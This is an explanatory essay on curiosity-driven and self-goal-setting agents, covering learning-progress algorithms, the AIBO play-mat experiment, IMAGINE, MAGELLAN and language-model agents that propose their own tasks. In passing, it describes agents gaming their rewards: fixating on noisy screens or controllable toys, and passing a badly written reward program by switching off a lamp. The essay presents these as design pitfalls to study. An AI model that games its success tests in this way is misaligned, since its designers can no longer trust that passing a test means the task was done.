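If the robot looks for the largest error, it chooses the television and never leaves, and if it looks for the smallest, it stares at the wall. If it looks for the greatest decrease in error, it chooses the lamp, because the lamp is the only one of the three it is learning about. Once its error on the lamp stops falling, at 0.03 for example, the lamp offers no more progress than the wall, and the robot moves on to something else, perhaps the ball.

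This gives a reason for the preference for intermediate novelty that Berlyne described, since there is little to learn from what is already familiar or hopelessly confusing. But an intermediate error does not guarantee learning. If half the television screen were blank and the other half noisy, the robot's average error might be 0.25, the same as its recent error on the lamp, yet it would learn nothing by watching.

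The robot also has to compare its errors in similar situations. Some early systems measured the fall in error from one moment to the next, regardless of what the robot was doing. When such a robot turns from the television to the wall, its error drops from 0.50 to 0.02. That counts as progress of 0.48, more than three times the progress it makes with the lamp, although it has learned nothing. It will therefore tend to switch between activities just to produce these drops in error. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber avoided this problem by comparing errors within the same situation. However, he tested the idea in a grid world, where a robot can return to exactly the same square. A physical robot never has exactly the same sensor readings twice, so it needs a way to decide which situations are similar.

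### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

Oudeyer and colleagues' algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, forms these groups of similar situations as it runs. It treats every combination of sensor readings and motor settings as a point in a "sensorimotor space" and repeats the following steps.

1. It stores each experience: what the sensors registered, what the robot did, and what the sensors registered next.
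2. It divides the space into regions. At first there is only one. When a region contains more than a set number of experiences, about 250 in the experiments, the program cuts it in two at some value of a single sensor or motor setting. It picks the cut that makes the outcomes within each half as similar as possible.
3. It predicts the result of the next action with a small learning program that belongs to the relevant region and has learned only from experiences there. In the experiments, this program based its predictions on the most similar past cases.
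4. It compares the prediction with what happened and adds the squared error to the region's list.
5. It computes the region's learning progress, which is the average error 15 entries ago minus the average error now. Each average covers roughly the last 25 errors on the list at that point.
6. It considers a sample of possible actions, finds the region that each would fall into, and takes the action whose region has the highest progress. Some of the time, typically 35%, it acts at random instead.

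The averages keep a short run of lucky guesses about the television from being counted as progress. The list for each region grows only when the robot acts in that region, so its record of the lamp stays unchanged while it acts on the ball. The random actions are therefore necessary to update the estimates for regions the robot has stopped choosing. Without them, it might ignore the ball forever after a few attempts that showed little progress.

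In a first test, a simulated two-wheeled robot shared a room with a toy that responded to sound. One range of pitches made the toy move at random, and another made it jump to the robot, which was easy to predict. A third range made the toy stand still, so its distance from the robot depended on how the robot drove. This was harder to learn to predict, but possible. The robot started without the information that pitch mattered more than wheel speed. After about 250 random actions, it made its first cut along pitch. It then chose mostly sounds that made the toy jump, and later mostly those that made it stand still. It rarely chose the sounds that made the toy move at random.

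Oudeyer and colleagues compared this robot with one that sought the largest error and one that acted at random. They scored each robot on how well it predicted the toy's distance in the difficult but learnable case. The random robot was ahead at first, because the curious one was still exploring the easy sounds. But over 100 repetitions, the curious robot reached its final level of accuracy about 2.6 times faster than the random one and made smaller errors after that. It also learned faster than the robot that sought errors. The experimenters had designed the room with an easy part, a hard part and an impossible part, which should favour following progress most.

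### The Playground Experiment

The same group then tried the algorithm on a physical robot, Sony's dog-shaped AIBO, on a baby's play mat. The robot could reach one toy to bite and another to bash with its leg. It couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, which required two settings; crouch and bite in the direction it was facing, which added a third; or bash with a chosen strength and angle. Its three yes-or-no sensors detected whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it.

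Nothing in the program linked biting to the first toy or bashing to the second. The robot also had to discover that it could detect a swinging toy only by looking at it. When it acted at random, it almost never bit or moved anything.

In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the robot began with random actions, then stopped biting and bashing for a while and only moved its head. Next it went through a period of biting in all directions, mostly at empty air, and a similar period of bashing. It returned to looking, this time around one of the objects, as if studying how it came into and went out of view. After that it concentrated on biting the toy that could be bitten, and finally on bashing the toy that could be bashed. The experimenters had not specified these activities or their order.

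A run on the real robot took nearly a day, so to find out how regular the order was, the group recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, trained a model of the play mat on them, and ran the algorithm 200 times in the model. The robot reached a period of repeatedly biting the right toy in every run, and a period of repeatedly bashing the right toy in 78% of them. It concentrated on biting before bashing in 92% of runs. In 93% it went through a phase of indiscriminate biting before focusing on the right toy, but it followed the corresponding order for bashing in only 57%.

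The full sequence was less common. Only 34% of runs began with just looking and then moved from indiscriminate to well-aimed actions for both biting and bashing. The figure was 53% when runs that didn't begin with looking were also counted. In one unusual run, the robot concentrated on bashing the right toy before concentrating on anything else. Oudeyer and colleagues compare this mixture of regularity and variation to infancy, since most babies sit before they crawl but some crawl first.

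The results show that an orderly sequence can arise without a timetable, though the designers' choices may have shaped it. Looking has two settings, biting three and bashing four, and the robot usually took them up in that order, presumably because an action with fewer settings is quicker to learn about. If the designers had given biting more settings than bashing, the robot might well have taken up bashing before biting. They also arranged for the toys to come to rest before each new action, so the robot never had to deal with the lasting effects of what it had done.

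The algorithm is also short-sighted, because it selects each action only by the learning progress predicted for that action. The robot would have no reason to go down a dull corridor, even if the most interesting object were at the far end. The group chose this simplification to keep the results easy to interpret, and suggested that reinforcement learning methods for delayed rewards could remove it.

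### Whether people follow learning progress

Oudeyer and colleagues speculate that infants might also be driven by learning progress. In their first two months, babies repeat movements of their own arms and legs, which are comparatively easy to predict. They then pay more attention to people and, from about five months, to objects. A drive for learning progress would lead them from each interest to the next as the earlier one became predictable. This is an interpretation of what psychologists had already observed, and many other theories could explain the same sequence. The group also expects this to be only one of several drives in children.

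Direct tests came later. In *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning* (2020), Poli, Serino and colleagues showed eight-month-old babies sequences of an object appearing in different places on a screen, with some sequences more predictable than others. They used an eye-tracker to follow the babies' gaze and a mathematical model of an ideal learner to calculate how much was left to learn from each sequence. The babies tended to keep watching a sequence while the model was making progress on it, and to look away when its progress slowed.

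Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, including Oudeyer, tested nearly 400 adults in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021). They played an online game in which they guessed which food various monsters liked and found out at once whether they were right. Three of the four monster families had preferences that followed rules, each harder than the last, while the fourth had random, unlearnable preferences. After 15 compulsory guesses for each family, the players made 250 more, choosing the family each time. The experimenters told one group to prepare for a test and let the other play as they liked.

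The researchers then compared mathematical models of how the players chose. A player's choice of family might depend on their success rate, meaning the share of recent guesses they had got right, and on their learning progress, meaning how much that share had been changing. Models that included learning progress fitted the choices best, but people also used their success rate to avoid families that had become too easy.

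This supports the idea that people keep track of their progress, though it leaves open whether they find progress itself rewarding. A player might return to a family of monsters because she is improving or because she wants to finish what she has started, and both motives would produce much the same choices. The players also had an easier problem than the robot on the play mat, because the game had already sorted the monsters into four families with separate records of success, whereas the robot had to discover which experiences belonged together.

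### How curiosity gets stuck

Learning progress solves the television problem, but a system that generates its own rewards can get stuck in other ways. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) examines the main rewards of this kind and proposes experiments for overcoming their weaknesses.

Designers who want to keep a reward for surprise can work around noise by training a second network to infer the robot's action from the situations before and after it. To do this, the network has to pick out the features of the world that the robot's actions affect. If the robot computes its surprise from those features alone, it should ignore the television, which it can't influence. This is likely to work less well if the robot finds a remote control that switches the television to a random channel, because the picture then depends partly on what the robot does.

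A different reward, called empowerment, measures how much control an agent has over what happens next. It is the largest value, over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, of

uncertainty about the next state − uncertainty about the next state once the action is known.

If the robot can drive in any of four directions and reliably arrive where it intended, the first term is 2 bits and the second is zero, so its empowerment is 2 bits. Random noise adds nothing to empowerment, because the uncertainty it creates remains even when the action is known. But if someone replaces the lamp's switch with a dial that the robot can turn to any of 16 settings in one movement, the dial offers 4 bits of control, and a robot that seeks control may keep turning it indefinitely. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and compares it to the appeal of computer games.

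Rewards for gaining information have a similar weakness. They can distinguish a noisy screen from an unexplored corridor, since the robot learns about the state of the world only from the corridor. But every throw of a fair die also gives new information about which side came up, so a robot with this reward could go on throwing dice for ever. Rewards for learning progress are less vulnerable to this, because the robot doesn't get better at predicting the next throw. However, once it has learned all it can about the lamp and the ball, nothing in the room offers further progress, so these rewards run out and its choices become more or less arbitrary.

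One remedy is to combine rewards that fail in different ways. For instance, a robot might get a reward for developing skills that another program can tell apart by looking at where the robot is. It could earn this reward without going far, by taking tiny steps from its starting point in slightly different directions. A second reward for reaching places far from those it has already visited would push it outwards.

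Belikov doubts that changes to the agent alone can prevent camping, and looks for a remedy in the environment. People who are hooked on a game eventually have to stop and eat. In the proposed experiment, every action uses energy, and an agent that is low on energy moves more weakly and less accurately. Suppose the robot's gripper slips when its battery is low, so each attempt to turn the dial ends at random on one of four neighbouring settings. The robot's control then falls from 4 bits to 2. If it takes future control into account, it has a reason to recharge, even though its reward has no term for energy. In CLARION, by contrast, the designer builds in an energy drive.

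Other agents could also make camping harder. Prey that learns to escape would keep changing the problem for a predator, and rivals might take away its toy. But other agents might not prevent camping if the rivals are predictable, or if each agent settles down with its own toy. Belikov plans to test several rewards in a world of predators and prey that also contains a controllable toy and a noisy television. Heplans to measure how long the agents spend on the toy, how widely they explore and how well they maintain their energy. An important comparison would remove the effect of energy on movement, to test whether scarcity explains any change in behaviour. These experiments have no results yet, and the approach would shift some of the design work from the agent to its surroundings.

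### Attention without goals

Belikov also proposes an agent with two levels. The lower level would first explore, rewarded for a mixture of learning progress, surprise and variety. This stage does not give the agent anything to aim for, so a higher level would later choose target states, and the lower level would be rewarded for getting closer to them.

The same is true of the robot on the play mat. It estimated its learning progress in each region and predicted what its sensors would register after each action, but it never compared those predictions with a result it was trying to bring about. It repeatedly bit the right toy because its predictions about biting that toy were improving. By Elliot and Fryer's definition, it had no goal of getting the toy into its mouth. Learning progress was not a goal by that definition either, because it served only as the robot's reward.

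Oudeyer and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They asked whether goals could emerge in a system that has no explicit symbols for them, and called this one of the hardest problems for developmental approaches. Later systems such as MAGELLAN measure progress over goals instead of regions, but this requires a system that can already represent goals. A robot with only this kind of curiosity could learn to predict exactly when the lamp would light up, then lose interest and leave, whether the lamp was on or off.

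## The developmental view: agents that set their own goals

To give such a robot a reason to control whether the lamp is on, developmental researchers based its reward on progress in achieving goals instead of progress in prediction. Oudeyer and Kaplan suggested this change in 2007, according to the survey by Colas and colleagues. A robot may accurately predict that a hard push will send the ball into the wall and still have a lot to learn about making the ball stop in the corner.

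There was also a practical reason to have agents set their own goals. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, point out that most of the movements a robot could make are useless or redundant. If a wheeled robot picks motor settings at random, it will usually miss the ball, and it learns little from many different movements that all miss. If it first picks a place for the ball and then looks for a movement that would send it there, it spreads its effort over different results.

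### A goal as a pair

Colas and colleagues turn the psychologists' definition of a goal into a pair,

g = (z, R),

where z is a compact representation of the goal and R is the goal-achievement function, the test that tells the system how close it is. If the robot wants the ball three metres along the room and four metres across, z is (3, 4). R might be the distance between the ball and that point with a minus sign in front, so that closer is better. It might also be a simple yes-or-no test that gives 1 if the ball is within ten centimetres of the point and 0 otherwise. Designers usually write one function that takes any z as an input, so the robot doesn't need a separate test for every point on the floor.

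The definition also requires commitment, which here comes from the policy. A goal-conditioned policy takes both the current situation and z as input, so the robot moves differently in the same room when its goal is different. Colas and colleagues use the term "skill" for a goal together with a policy for reaching it.

R can express more than a final position. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer give the example of a wheeled robot that scores its attempts to push a ball by

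R = α × exp(−|d* − d|²) + β × w + (1 − α − β) × exp(−e²).

Here d* is how far and in which direction the robot aims to move the ball, d is how the ball actually moved, w is the closest the robot came to a wall, and e is the energy it used. The representation z consists of d*, α and β. With α at 0.5 and β at 0, the goal is to move the ball as intended while saving energy, and a perfect push that uses one unit of energy scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.37, or about 0.68. With α at 0 and β at 1, the goal is to stay away from walls, and the ball's movement no longer affects the score.

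Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, a system that contains its own reward function R can score any past attempt against any goal, including goals it set only later.

### The loop, and how a failure becomes a success

Researchers call these systems intrinsically motivated goal exploration processes. They all follow roughly the same loop. Here is how the robot might carry it out with the ball.

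1. Generate. The robot produces possible goals, in this case points on the floor.
2. Select. It chooses (3, 4), perhaps because its aim in that part of the room has been improving.
3. Attempt. It gives z = (3, 4) to its policy and pushes. The ball stops at (1, 4).
4. Score. The ball is two metres off, so the yes-or-no test gives 0.
5. Relabel. The robot copies the record of the attempt and replaces the goal in the copy with (1, 4). By that standard the same push was a complete success, and the test gives 1.
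6. Update. It trains its policy on both records. A more ambitious system would also update the way it represents goals, its test of success and its rule for selecting goals.

The fifth step, hindsight relabelling, makes the loop practical. A beginner with a strict test fails almost every time, and a long series of zero scores contains no information about which pushes were better. After relabelling, nearly every push is a correct example of how to get the ball somewhere. Colas and colleagues credit the technique with dramatically reducing the experience such systems need.

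Relabelling is valid because the ball's path depends on the push, not on what the robot was trying to do. It can mislead when something other than the push affected the result. If a person kicks the ball while the robot is pushing it, the relabelled record will pair the push with a position that the push would not normally produce.

How a robot selects goals matters because some goals in a large space are trivial, some are impossible, and others only become possible once the robot has learned something simpler. One approach is to choose goals of intermediate difficulty, such as those the robot achieves about half the time. But as with intermediate prediction error, chance can put a goal in this range, as when a faulty lamp lights up on half of all presses. Choosing goals by progress in competence avoids this, because the robot's success rate with the lamp doesn't improve. Some systems also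 multiply progress by the current failure rate, so that between two goals with equal progress they practise the one they are worse at.

### Goals as states, images and sentences

The form of z determines which goals a system can have. In most systems, z is a target state, such as the coordinates of a block or of the robot itself, and R measures the distance to it. Engineers choose the coordinates and write the distance function, and the system learns only how to reach the targets and perhaps which to practise. Such goals are easy to score but narrow. A robot whose goals are floor coordinates can't aim to have the ball "anywhere except near the dock" unless someone extends the representation.

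Images require less advance knowledge of what matters in the room. The robot collects pictures as it explores and uses them to train a generative model, a network that compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and can turn such lists back into pictures. These lists serve as z. The robot can draw a new list from the model, which corresponds to an imagined picture of the room, and then try to make its camera show something similar. *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018) addressed the problem of learning the goal space itself, using observations of another agent.

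If the success test, R, simply compares the compressed pictures, the noisy television may matter as much as the ball, and the robot can fail because the static on the screen doesn't match the goal picture. Some researchers therefore train R as well. One method in the survey learns to estimate the number of steps from one situation to another, and another learns a measure of similarity that covers only what the agent can control. A limit that is harder to remove is that a model trained on pictures of the room produces more pictures like them, so the robot's goals stay within the range of what it has already seen.

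Sentences can go beyond that range to describe a whole class of situations, as in "grow any blue object", or a relation, as in "sort objects by size". For a goal in words, R is a classifier that takes a sentence and a scene and outputs whether the sentence is true of the scene. The system has to learn what the words mean, usually by training a language encoder, which converts sentences into lists of numbers, together with the policy or the classifier. This requires correct examples, so somebody has to talk to the robot or label its experience.

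These tests usually check a single moment, which rules out goals such as "jump twice". A system can pursue such goals if its representation covers a period of time, as in Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer's experiments.

### A robot that discovers tools

In one experiment, a humanoid robot could reach two joysticks with its left arm. The right joystick controlled a second, smaller robot that could hit a tennis ball in an arena. When the ball moved fast enough, a ring of lights came on, and when it touched the edge of the arena, it produced a sound. To make a sound on purpose, the humanoid had to use the joystick to move the small robot, and the small robot to move the ball. The left joystick controlled nothing. There were also two simulated objects that moved at random and six that never moved, and the program did not distinguish these from the useful ones.

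Each of the 15 objects, including the robot's own hand, had a goal space. A goal was a path for the object to follow during a five-second movement. The robot searched its memory for the movement whose result had come closest to the goal, varied it slightly and tried it. It stored every result. This had the same effect as relabelling, because an attempt that failed to move the hand as planned but knocked a joystick became a starting point for joystick goals.

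Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer compared five ways of choosing what to try:

- random movements, with no goals at all;
- random goals for random objects;
- goals for the ball only, as an engineer who cared only about the ball might choose;
- a fixed curriculum, which spent equal time on the hand, left joystick, right joystick, small robot, ball, light and sound, in that order;
- goals for whichever objects the robot was making most progress with, apart from a 20% share of random choices.

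Each trial lasted 5,000 movements and took roughly eight to ten hours on two Raspberry Pi computers. To measure exploration, the researchers divided the possible positions of each object into small cells and counted how many cells the object had visited.

Random movement explored hand positions well and almost nothing else. Robots that set goals for all the objects did far better, and only they discovered the light and the sound. Robots that set goals only for the ball did no better than random movement for any object, including the ball, because they kept setting goals for a ball they had no way to move. The fixed curriculum worked in some trials and failed in others, depending on whether the robot happened to discover the next object before its time with the current one ran out.

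The records of the robots with random goals show why a variety of goals helped. When these robots aimed to move the hand, they touched the left joystick in about 10% of attempts and the right joystick almost never. When they aimed to move the left joystick, they hit the right one about 5% of the time, so practising with the left joystick was useful even though it controlled nothing. Aiming for the right joystick moved the small robot in about 15% of attempts, compared with less than 5% when they aimed for the hand or left joystick.

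These results support self-set goals more clearly than they support learning progress. Robots that chose goals at random explored about as well as those that followed progress, although about half of their attempts involved objects they could not control. The experiment was also small, with one trial of random movement and three of each other method. Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2022) later published a longer version under the same title, which added simulated environments, including one in the game Minecraft. Again, agents learned to control a target object much more efficiently if they explored many objects than if they concentrated on the target. Forestier and colleagues also found that the curriculum the agents produced for themselves was about as efficient as one designed by an expert, which is useful where no expert knows the right order for learning the skills.

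The engineers gave the robot a tracking system that supplied the position of every object, and a ready-made goal space with a distance function for each one. The robot discovered that it could use a joystick as a tool, but the engineers had already chosen the joystick as an object worth having goals about.

### IMAGINE: new goals from old words

IMAGINE is a learning program that produces goals its designers did not list. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*. They took the idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who observed that children talk to themselves while they play and use this speech to come up with plans and goals.

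IMAGINE controls a hand in a flat simulated world. Each scene contains three objects, which might be a dog, a cactus, a sofa or any of 29 other types. The hand can move, grasp objects, and make animals grow by bringing them food or water, or plants by bringing them water. The program starts with no knowledge of this world or of any words.

A second program acts as a caregiver. At the end of each episode it describes what happened, with phrases such as "grasp red cat", but gives no instructions or rewards. IMAGINE stores each description as a possible goal and also uses it to train a classifier that tests whether a goal has been achieved. If the caregiver describes the final scene as "grasp red cat", that scene and sentence form a positive example. Every stored description that the caregiver did not use becomes a negative example for the same scene. After enough episodes, the classifier can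 judge scenes without the caregiver's descriptions, so IMAGINE can practise goals alone.

To invent goals, IMAGINE looks for pairs of sentences that differ in only one word, and treats the differing words as interchangeable. From "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it learns that "grasp" and "grow" can replace each other. It has also received "grasp green tree", so it produces "grow green tree", a sentence it has never received. When imagination is on, half of the goals it selects come from the caregiver's descriptions and half from its own recombinations.

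Some of the new sentences are nonsense, and others, such as "grow red lamp", describe impossible goals. A goal like "grow green tree" is useful only if the classifier that tests for success can sensibly judge whether a tree has grown, without ever having received an example of a grown tree. The researchers therefore built both the classifier and the policy to process each object separately with the same network, so that what the network learns about growth in animals can carry over to plants.

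The researchers' grammar describes 256 goals that can be achieved in this world. The caregiver mentioned only some of them, and the researchers used the rest as a test. IMAGINE achieved more of these unmentioned goals and explored more widely with imagination than without it. The researchers measured exploration by counting interactions that a person would take to be deliberate, including some that achieve nothing in this world, such as bringing water to a piece of furniture.

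This is a modest but real case of a system going beyond the goals it was given. It still depends on the caregiver, though. Its vocabulary comes entirely from the caregiver's descriptions, so it could never arrive at "cast a shadow on the wall" if nobody had mentioned shadows. The caregiver also puts the objects that the chosen goal requires in each scene, along with some distractions, so IMAGINE did not have to find a green tree before trying to grow it. Colas and colleagues modelled this on the way parents adjust a task to what a child can nearly do.

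### MAGELLAN: estimating progress on 25,000 goals

Language makes it harder for an agent to select goals, because the number of possible goals becomes enormous. A robot with 15 objects can keep a separate record of its progress with each. If its goals are tens of thousands of sentences, it may never try most of them twice, so it can't measure its progress by comparing attempts at the same goal. One solution is to have experts sort the goals into groups, so that the system can measure its average progress in each group. But the experts must know in advance which goals belong together.

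*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to predict its own success. The agent is Flan-T5, a small model with 248 million parameters, which reads a goal and a description of a scene and chooses actions. A separately trained version of the same model reads the same text, and a small network on top of it outputs C, the estimated probability that the agent will succeed.

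The estimator learns from the results of recent attempts. If r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, training reduces the quantity

−[r × log C + (1 − r) × log(1 − C)].

When the agent succeeds at a goal that the estimator gave a 0.10 chance, the loss is 2.3. If the estimate was 0.90, the loss is only 0.1. Surprising results therefore change the estimator most. Because the language model represents similar goals in similar ways, succeeding at growing a carrot also raises the estimate for growing a tomato, even if the agent has never tried to.

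MAGELLAN keeps old copies of the estimator, and calculates progress on a goal as the absolute difference between the current estimate and the estimate from a copy about 100 updates old:

progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_before(g)|.

Because progress is measured as an absolute value, the agent also favours goals it is getting worse at, so it goes back to skills it is forgetting. When training begins, the agent chooses all its goals at random. The random share then falls to 20%, and the rest of the time the agent chooses each goal with a probability proportional to the absolute value of its progress on it.

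Suppose there are only three goals. The estimate for "grow carrot" has risen from 0.10 to 0.35 and the estimate for "grasp rabbit" from 0.90 to 0.92, while "grow desk" has stayed at 0. Total progress is 0.25 + 0.02 + 0 = 0.27. Each goal gets a third of the random 20%, plus a share of the remaining 80% in proportion to its progress.

| Goal | Progress | From random choice | From progress | Total |
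|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow carrot | 0.25 | 6.7% | 0.25/0.27 × 80% = 74.1% | 80.7% |
| Grasp rabbit | 0.02 | 6.7% | 0.02/0.27 × 80% = 5.9% | 12.6% |
| Grow desk | 0 | 6.7% | 0% | 6.7% |

The agent will try to grow the carrot about four times out of five. As in Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, the random choices let it recheck activities that have shown no progress, such as growing the desk.

Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a text-only world. A goal combines an instruction with a set of objects in the scene. The agent can grasp things, water seeds, feed grown plants to young herbivores and feed grown herbivores to young carnivores. Growing a lion takes at least ten actions in the right order, and the agent fails if it hasn't finished after 15. Most goals are impossible, sometimes for reasons that are not obvious, as when the scene has a lion cub and a calf but no water for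 the plant the calf needs to eat.

The researchers sampled 25,000 of about 20 million combinations. Of these, 80% were impossible, 16% involved grasping, 3.2% growing plants, 0.7% growing herbivores and 0.1% growing carnivores. Only about 25 goals involved growing carnivores, so an agent that chose goals at random would attempt one about once in a thousand episodes.

The researchers trained each agent for 500,000 episodes and repeated the experiment with eight random seeds. MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category of possible goals. Neither random selection nor a method that kept a separate record for each goal managed this. When the researchers froze the estimator's language model and trained only the small network on top, the agent got no further than growing plants. So the word similarities the model had already learned were not enough, and it had to learn which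 goals were alike for this agent in this world. By the end of training, it had also grouped many of the impossible goals by what was missing, such as water.

One method learned faster than MAGELLAN by measuring progress over five groups that experts had prepared, four for the kinds of possible goal and one for everything impossible. Gaven and colleagues attribute its advantage to its random choices. MAGELLAN chooses at random among individual goals, so about 80% of its random choices are impossible, whereas the other method chose at random among the groups, only one of which was impossible. Once only a fifth of choices are random, about 16% of all MAGELLAN's attempts are random choices of impossible goals, compared with 4% for the other method. However, experts had to identify every impossible goal beforehand, and Gaven and colleagues expect the other method to fail completely without that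 help.

MAGELLAN also made reasonable estimates for goals that were not in its training set. Its estimates differed from the agent's real success rate by an average of 0.11, compared with 0.09 for the method with expert groups. The method with separate records had an average error of 0.53, because it had to assume that the agent would fail at any new goal. MAGELLAN did worst on unfamiliar carnivore goals, where it overestimated the agent's chances, with an error of 0.30.

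The evidence comes from a small model in an artificial world where every attempt has a definite result, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from it to real-world learning. But the experiments show that a system can learn to judge its own abilities well enough to organise its practice, across more goals than a person could practically rank by hand.

### Whether choosing goals is enough

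One could object that MAGELLAN has no goals of its own. The researchers wrote the instructions, sampled the 25,000 combinations and supplied the function that determines whether the agent has succeeded. They also chose learning progress as its objective. The agent only decides what to practise next, and can't choose to stop.

Colas and colleagues had already answered this kind of objection in their survey by treating autonomy over goals as a matter of degree. They distinguish four things a system might learn: how to represent goals, which representations count as valid goals, which goals to select, and how to tell whether it has achieved them. They call a system autotelic if it selects its own goals, and consider it more advanced the more of the other three it learns.

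| | Representation | Range of valid goals | Selection | Success test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use robot | Supplied | Supplied | Follows learned estimates of progress | Supplied |
| IMAGINE | Learned | Extended by swapping words | Random | Learned |
| MAGELLAN | Supplied as sentences, which the model learns to interpret | Supplied | Follows learned estimates of progress | Supplied |

IMAGINE and MAGELLAN each handle what the other leaves to its designers, and there is no obvious obstacle to combining them. IMAGINE would particularly benefit, because it wastes practice on goals like "grow red lamp", which an estimator of progress could learn to avoid. Robotic architectures such as GRAIL, which forms goals from changes the robot detects in its surroundings, widen the range of goals without language.

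The reply works well as a research programme because it helps engineers decide which parts to make learnable next. It is less convincing as an answer to whether the goals belong to the system. Colas and colleagues apply their definition to Agent57, a reinforcement learning program that picks, before each training episode, how much weight to give to novelty and how much to outside rewards. Its developers never described this as choosing a goal. According to the survey, Agent57 becomes autotelic if we count the mechanism that picks the weight as part of the agent, but redrawing that boundary changes nothing in the program. If a system can become autotelic this way, the word describes how we divide up a machine, and calling a machine autotelic isn't enough to establish whether it has goals in any stronger sense.

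The systems also hold their goals very briefly. In MAGELLAN, a goal lasts for one episode of at most 15 actions, and then the agent selects another. The goal influences every action within the episode, so it satisfies the requirement of commitment. But unlike a belief-desire-intention program, the agent cannot carry a goal over to the next day or drop it early for a better one.

### Letting a language model write the goals

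Other projects, some older than MAGELLAN, have taken goal invention further by using large language models to propose the goals. These models already have the vocabulary that IMAGINE had to learn from its caregiver. According to *Is this machine playing?* (2026), recent systems use a language model to generate training problems, then filter or improve them using an explicit measure of interestingness, rewards calculated from the agent's behaviour, or programs that can check an answer.

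*CODE-SHARP* (2026) represents skills as a hierarchy of reward programs and aims to continually discover and develop new skills. A reward program is a goal-achievement function written as code, so a system that writes its own would supply R as well as z. This would remove one of the main limits of MAGELLAN. For the goal of casting the ball's shadow on the far wall, the system might write a test that looks for a round dark patch in the camera image. But a program can fail to test for the goal it is named after. If the robot's test only measured how dark the wall was, the robot could pass it by switching off the lamp.

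In most of these systems, the designers still build task generation into the loop. *Is this machine playing?* makes this point about *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, a 2025 project in which a language-model agent keeps notes in files and proposes its own tasks, but proposes them only because the procedure tells it to. The paper tests whether agents will experiment and play without such a prompt, in a world that did not exist when the models were trained. It then checks what the activity was good for by giving the agents unfamiliar goals and by editing their written notes. Other researchers have found that language-model agents left without a task sometimes start their own projects, even though nobody trained them with a loop of this kind.

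A language model may also propose different goals from those a curious person would choose. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports such a difference. Designers who use a language model to generate goals often rely on it for a human sense of what is worth trying, and this result is a reason to check whether it has one. A robot could receive a long list of sensible-sounding goals that omits the ones a child would practise first.

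## The training view: goal pursuit from large-scale training

According to the training view, people have written an enormous amount of text while trying to get things done, so a model that learns to continue this text and then practises many tasks should learn to pursue goals. It then only needs a connection to something it can act on. Supporters of this view hold that a system needs neither a purpose-built store of goals nor a period of exploration like an infant's. They also doubt that it needs designers to decide when it should write a goal, which designers usually still do when they use a language model to write goals.

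On this view, training can enable a system to pursue a goal someone gives it, and can also lead it to set goals when nobody has given it any. The first claim is fairly uncontroversial, since language-model agents now repair software on request, but the second is less clear.

### How training could produce goal pursuit

A language model is at first a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token, which is a word or part of a word, that could come next. Training reduces the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the passage is "The room went dark, so Anna felt along the wall for the", and the next word is "switch". A model that gave "switch" a probability of 0.05 has a loss of 3.0, and one that gave it 0.6 has a loss of 0.5. One way to make the better prediction is to represent what Anna wants. Representing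 what people want should help even more with longer texts, such as a forum thread in which someone spends three days trying to get a printer to work.

A low loss doesn't show that the model represents Anna's goal, because the model may only have learned that "switch" often follows "along the wall for the". Even if it does represent her goal, it doesn't keep that goal in other stories, and will just as readily continue one about a burglar who wants the lights off. Developers narrow the range of characters the model writes as by training it on examples of how a helpful assistant responds. After that, it mostly writes as a single character who tries to do what the user asks.

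Developers then give the model tasks with results they can check, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests, and reinforce whatever led to success. In one common method, group relative policy optimisation, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a score of

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where r is the attempt's own reward. If the model tries eight times and passes twice, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely.

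This formula doesn't refer to a goal, but on most tasks it helps to work out what would count as success, keep going after a setback and check the result. If these habits are common in successful attempts, training strengthens them across many tasks, and the model may carry them over to tasks it has never practised. This could plausibly be how a general ability to pursue goals arises. However, studies of finished models, including those below, can't separate the effects of this stage from those of imitation.

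A trained model also does nothing between requests. A program can turn it into an agent by repeatedly sending it a description of the situation, carrying out the action it writes, and sending back the result. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a goal that exists only in that text is lost when the session ends. Saving the goal in a file can preserve it. If the model controlling the robot writes "lamp still off, switch is behind the ball" in a file, and the program shows it the file the next morning, it can resume the goal. The goal is stored in the file and the network itself doesn't change, so if someone deleted the line overnight, the model would probably show no sign of having had the goal.

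### Prompting a model for its next goal

Voyager, a 2023 system built on OpenAI's GPT-4, was an early agent of this kind. As it explored the game Minecraft, a program prompted the model to propose tasks, and the model wrote code to carry them out. When a check confirmed that the code worked, the system stored it as a reusable skill. A routine for chopping wood could then become part of a routine for making a tool.

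Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, tried a similar approach outside games. They let Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion parameters, read and write files. At the start of each run, the agent reads any message from a user. It then proposes a task of its own, or refines or replaces the one the user gave it. It plans, writes code, observes what the code does, and then stores a summary for later runs. Its instructions also encourage it to be curious.

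The agent was good at solving the tasks it proposed but bad at choosing them. It didn't look around its directory unless the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often read the same files repeatedly. If it forgot to record that it had finished a task, it proposed the same one in the next run. Over several unsupervised runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognising square numbers. When a user asked for more novel tasks, it complied in the next run but didn't store the request, so the effect soon wore off.

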